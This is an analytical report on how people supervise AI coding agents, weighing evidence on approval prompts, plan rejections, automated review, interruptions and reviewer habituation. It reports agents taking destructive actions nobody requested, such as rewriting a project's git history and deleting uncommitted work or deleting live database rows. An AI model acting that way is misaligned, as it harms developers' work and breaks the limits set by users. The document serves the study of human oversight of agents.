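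Prevalence in daily use is also hard to measure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, using a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About 90% of the 16,118 episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer, and 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. In one of these, the agent rewrote a project's git history and deleted uncommitted work.

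This count does not measure the prevalence of harmful requests, because the records omit harm that nobody noticed during the session and mistakes that developers quietly fixed. The count is also sensitive to labeling errors. Tang and colleagues checked the model's severity labels against those of experts and found that it was right 64% of the time. If the model had underrated one episode in a thousand, the true number of serious cases would be more than twice as high.

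### Why people reject more plans

Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan describes the work in ordinary language, usually before the user has turned to something else, whereas a prompt may show one line of code while the user is in the middle of another task.

But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose a plan involves 16 separate choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single prompt. The chance of accepting all 16 is 0.97^16, or about 61%, so the user would reject about 39% of plans even if they examined each choice no more carefully than a single prompt.

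Some rejections may be requests for edits. A user who wants the agent to add a test or use a different file name can send the plan back with a comment, and a log might record this as a rejection even if the user thought the plan was safe. Refusing a single command is a clumsy way to request such a change, so the user may approve the command and ask for the change later.

The comments that users attach to rejected plans could help researchers distinguish corrections of an overreach, such as "only the branches on my machine", from edits, such as "call it cleanup.sh". An experiment would be more decisive. Half the participants could see a harmful action as a step in a plan and the other half could see the same action as a command, and researchers could compare how many in each group object. For now, the 39% figure is evidence only that users readily say no when it helps them get what they want.

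### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined what agents did in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under automated review. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

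The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. In a hypothetical case, each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 involve serious harm, and the system flags all 24. It also flags 357 harmless sessions under manual approval and 976 under automated review. Serious harm then makes up 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under automated review, although the risk to users is the same. Automated review could have more false flags if its sessions are longer and include more actions that look alarming. Anthropic does not publish the number of sessions behind the percentages.

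Users also chose their own mode, since automated review was still optional. Those who chose automated review may have been more experienced or had better backups, which would make it look safer than it is. Or they may have given their agents more ambitious and dangerous work, which would make it look less safe. The later change of default offers a fairer comparison because it reached some plans before others. Researchers could compare how much the rate of harm changed over the same weeks in plans that had the new default and plans that did not yet have it.

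Grading by a model adds another uncertainty. Random grading errors would affect both modes and mostly obscure the difference between them. A more serious problem would arise if the grading model failed to recognise the same harms as the automated reviewer. Those harms would be missing from the count, making automated review look safer than it is.

Even an accurate comparison would reflect users' allow-rules as well as their judgement. In a session under manual approval, a harmful action may run without a prompt because an allow-rule covers it, whereas automated review sets the broadest of these rules aside. Part of the gap could therefore come from requests that no person saw. To measure how well people judge prompts, Anthropic would have to report how many of the harmful actions a user had approved individually. The result points in the same direction as Anthropic's controlled experiment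 with 1,053 testers, which makes it more believable that automated review has an advantage, but not that the advantage is this large.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. It divided sessions into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops.

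| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | Around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary, an approach called management by exception. If experienced users had simply become complacent, they would probably interrupt less often.

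The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Once approval prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to object before the agent finishes, so some interruptions probably replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's defaults steer new users towards approval. The users who became experienced may also have differed from the others when they started. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day.

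A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most often, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's turns uninterrupted. If they interrupt for the same mix of reasons as other users, they supply missing context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

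Independent records suggest that developers mostly object after the agent has finished its turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that remained stable over the months of the study. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. They evidently disagreed with their agents far more often than a 3% refusal rate would suggest, although the two rates are not directly comparable because one turn can contain many actions. An objection after the turn can still lead to a badly written function being fixed, but it cannot stop the agent from deleting a branch.

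The case for moving away from approvals therefore depends largely on whether the operator can undo the agent's mistakes. From a sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because a model classified the actions, often with little information about the surrounding system. If it held for an operator whose agents take 1,000 actions a day, about 8 would need a decision beforehand and the rest could run freely. A person can reasonably be expected to read eight requests carefully, but full auto-approval would let those actions run without review too.

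Management by exception also requires someone to watch, and the median turn in Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds. Anthropic says effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, but its logs record only the interventions. The logs would look the same whether an operator watched for twenty minutes and found nothing wrong or was in another room.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 80 reports of trouble involving auto-approval, more than twice as many as involved uninformative prompts. These counts don't show which is riskier, because we don't know how many sessions ran in each mode. Auto-approval could account for more reports simply because the people who use it give their agents more to do.

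### Reviewers of agents' code

Programmers who review agents' finished code leave a richer record than people who answer prompts. On GitHub, a website for sharing and developing code, an agent submits its changes as a pull request, which a reviewer can approve, send back or comment on. The 400 reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, while 28% approved less often.

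Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling 22%, from 1.01 per review at first to 0.79 by the end. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most, which the study treats as a sign of habituation. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who found fewer faults would approve more often and comment less.

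In the study, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' later changes were no smaller than their earlier ones, so these probably hadn't become easier to check. Neither comparison shows whether the agents' code had improved, and the makers of all four main agents released updates during the period.

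The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This interval includes any time the request waited for the reviewer to open it, so the increase may not reflect greater care. Response times for approval prompts are ambiguous in the same way. A user who responds after ten minutes may have spent all ten considering the request, or may have been away and spent two seconds on it.

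*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later analysis of the same reviews, measured the comments' vocabulary, their references to specific code, and whether they asked a question or requested a change. None of these fell steadily as reviewers gained experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17.5 words. Reviewers seem to have made fewer comments of much the same kind. This weakens the idea that their reviews became perfunctory, though the comments can't reveal faults that reviewers no longer noticed. Changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in wording, so wording would be a poor early sign of habituation.

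Evidence of how the approved code turned out is missing. Baumann and colleagues provide a little, from a different group of developers. They used a program to scan code for known security weaknesses before and after each change. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written almost all the code, compared with 0.15 where the agent and the developer had written it together. Developers also kept more of the agent's lines when it had written almost all the code (65%, against 56%). They may have checked less, or they may have given the agent different kinds of work. Using the same method on the GitHub reviews could help show whether a rising approval rate came with more faults in the approved code.

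### When practitioners stop reading

In mid-2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise agents. Of the 107 who answered questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many also described looking only at part of a request, such as the file it named.

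Familiarity was the most common reason for reading less. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests began to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that reading every request defeats the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described generating, testing and shipping the code without reading anything. Others relaxed because the agent was working in a sandbox, which is a better reason if the sandbox contains whatever the agent might damage.

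People also described what makes them start reading again. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is a sensible way to ration attention, and it might explain how someone could approve 97% of prompts and still catch the harmful ones. But it works only if the harmful request looks unusual, and the branch deletion might not.

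These accounts probably make people look more careful than they are. In the same survey, 75 of the 107 respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully. The interviews and survey relied on volunteers, who may have stronger views about permissions than most users. People also can't report approving a harmful request if they didn't notice it was harmful.

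Survey answers and logs would be more useful if they came from the same people. With users' consent, researchers could log how long each prompt was visible on the active screen and whether the user opened anything to check it, then ask a few users that evening how they had decided. If someone claimed to read every deletion request but had answered most of them within a second, the researchers would know to believe the log.
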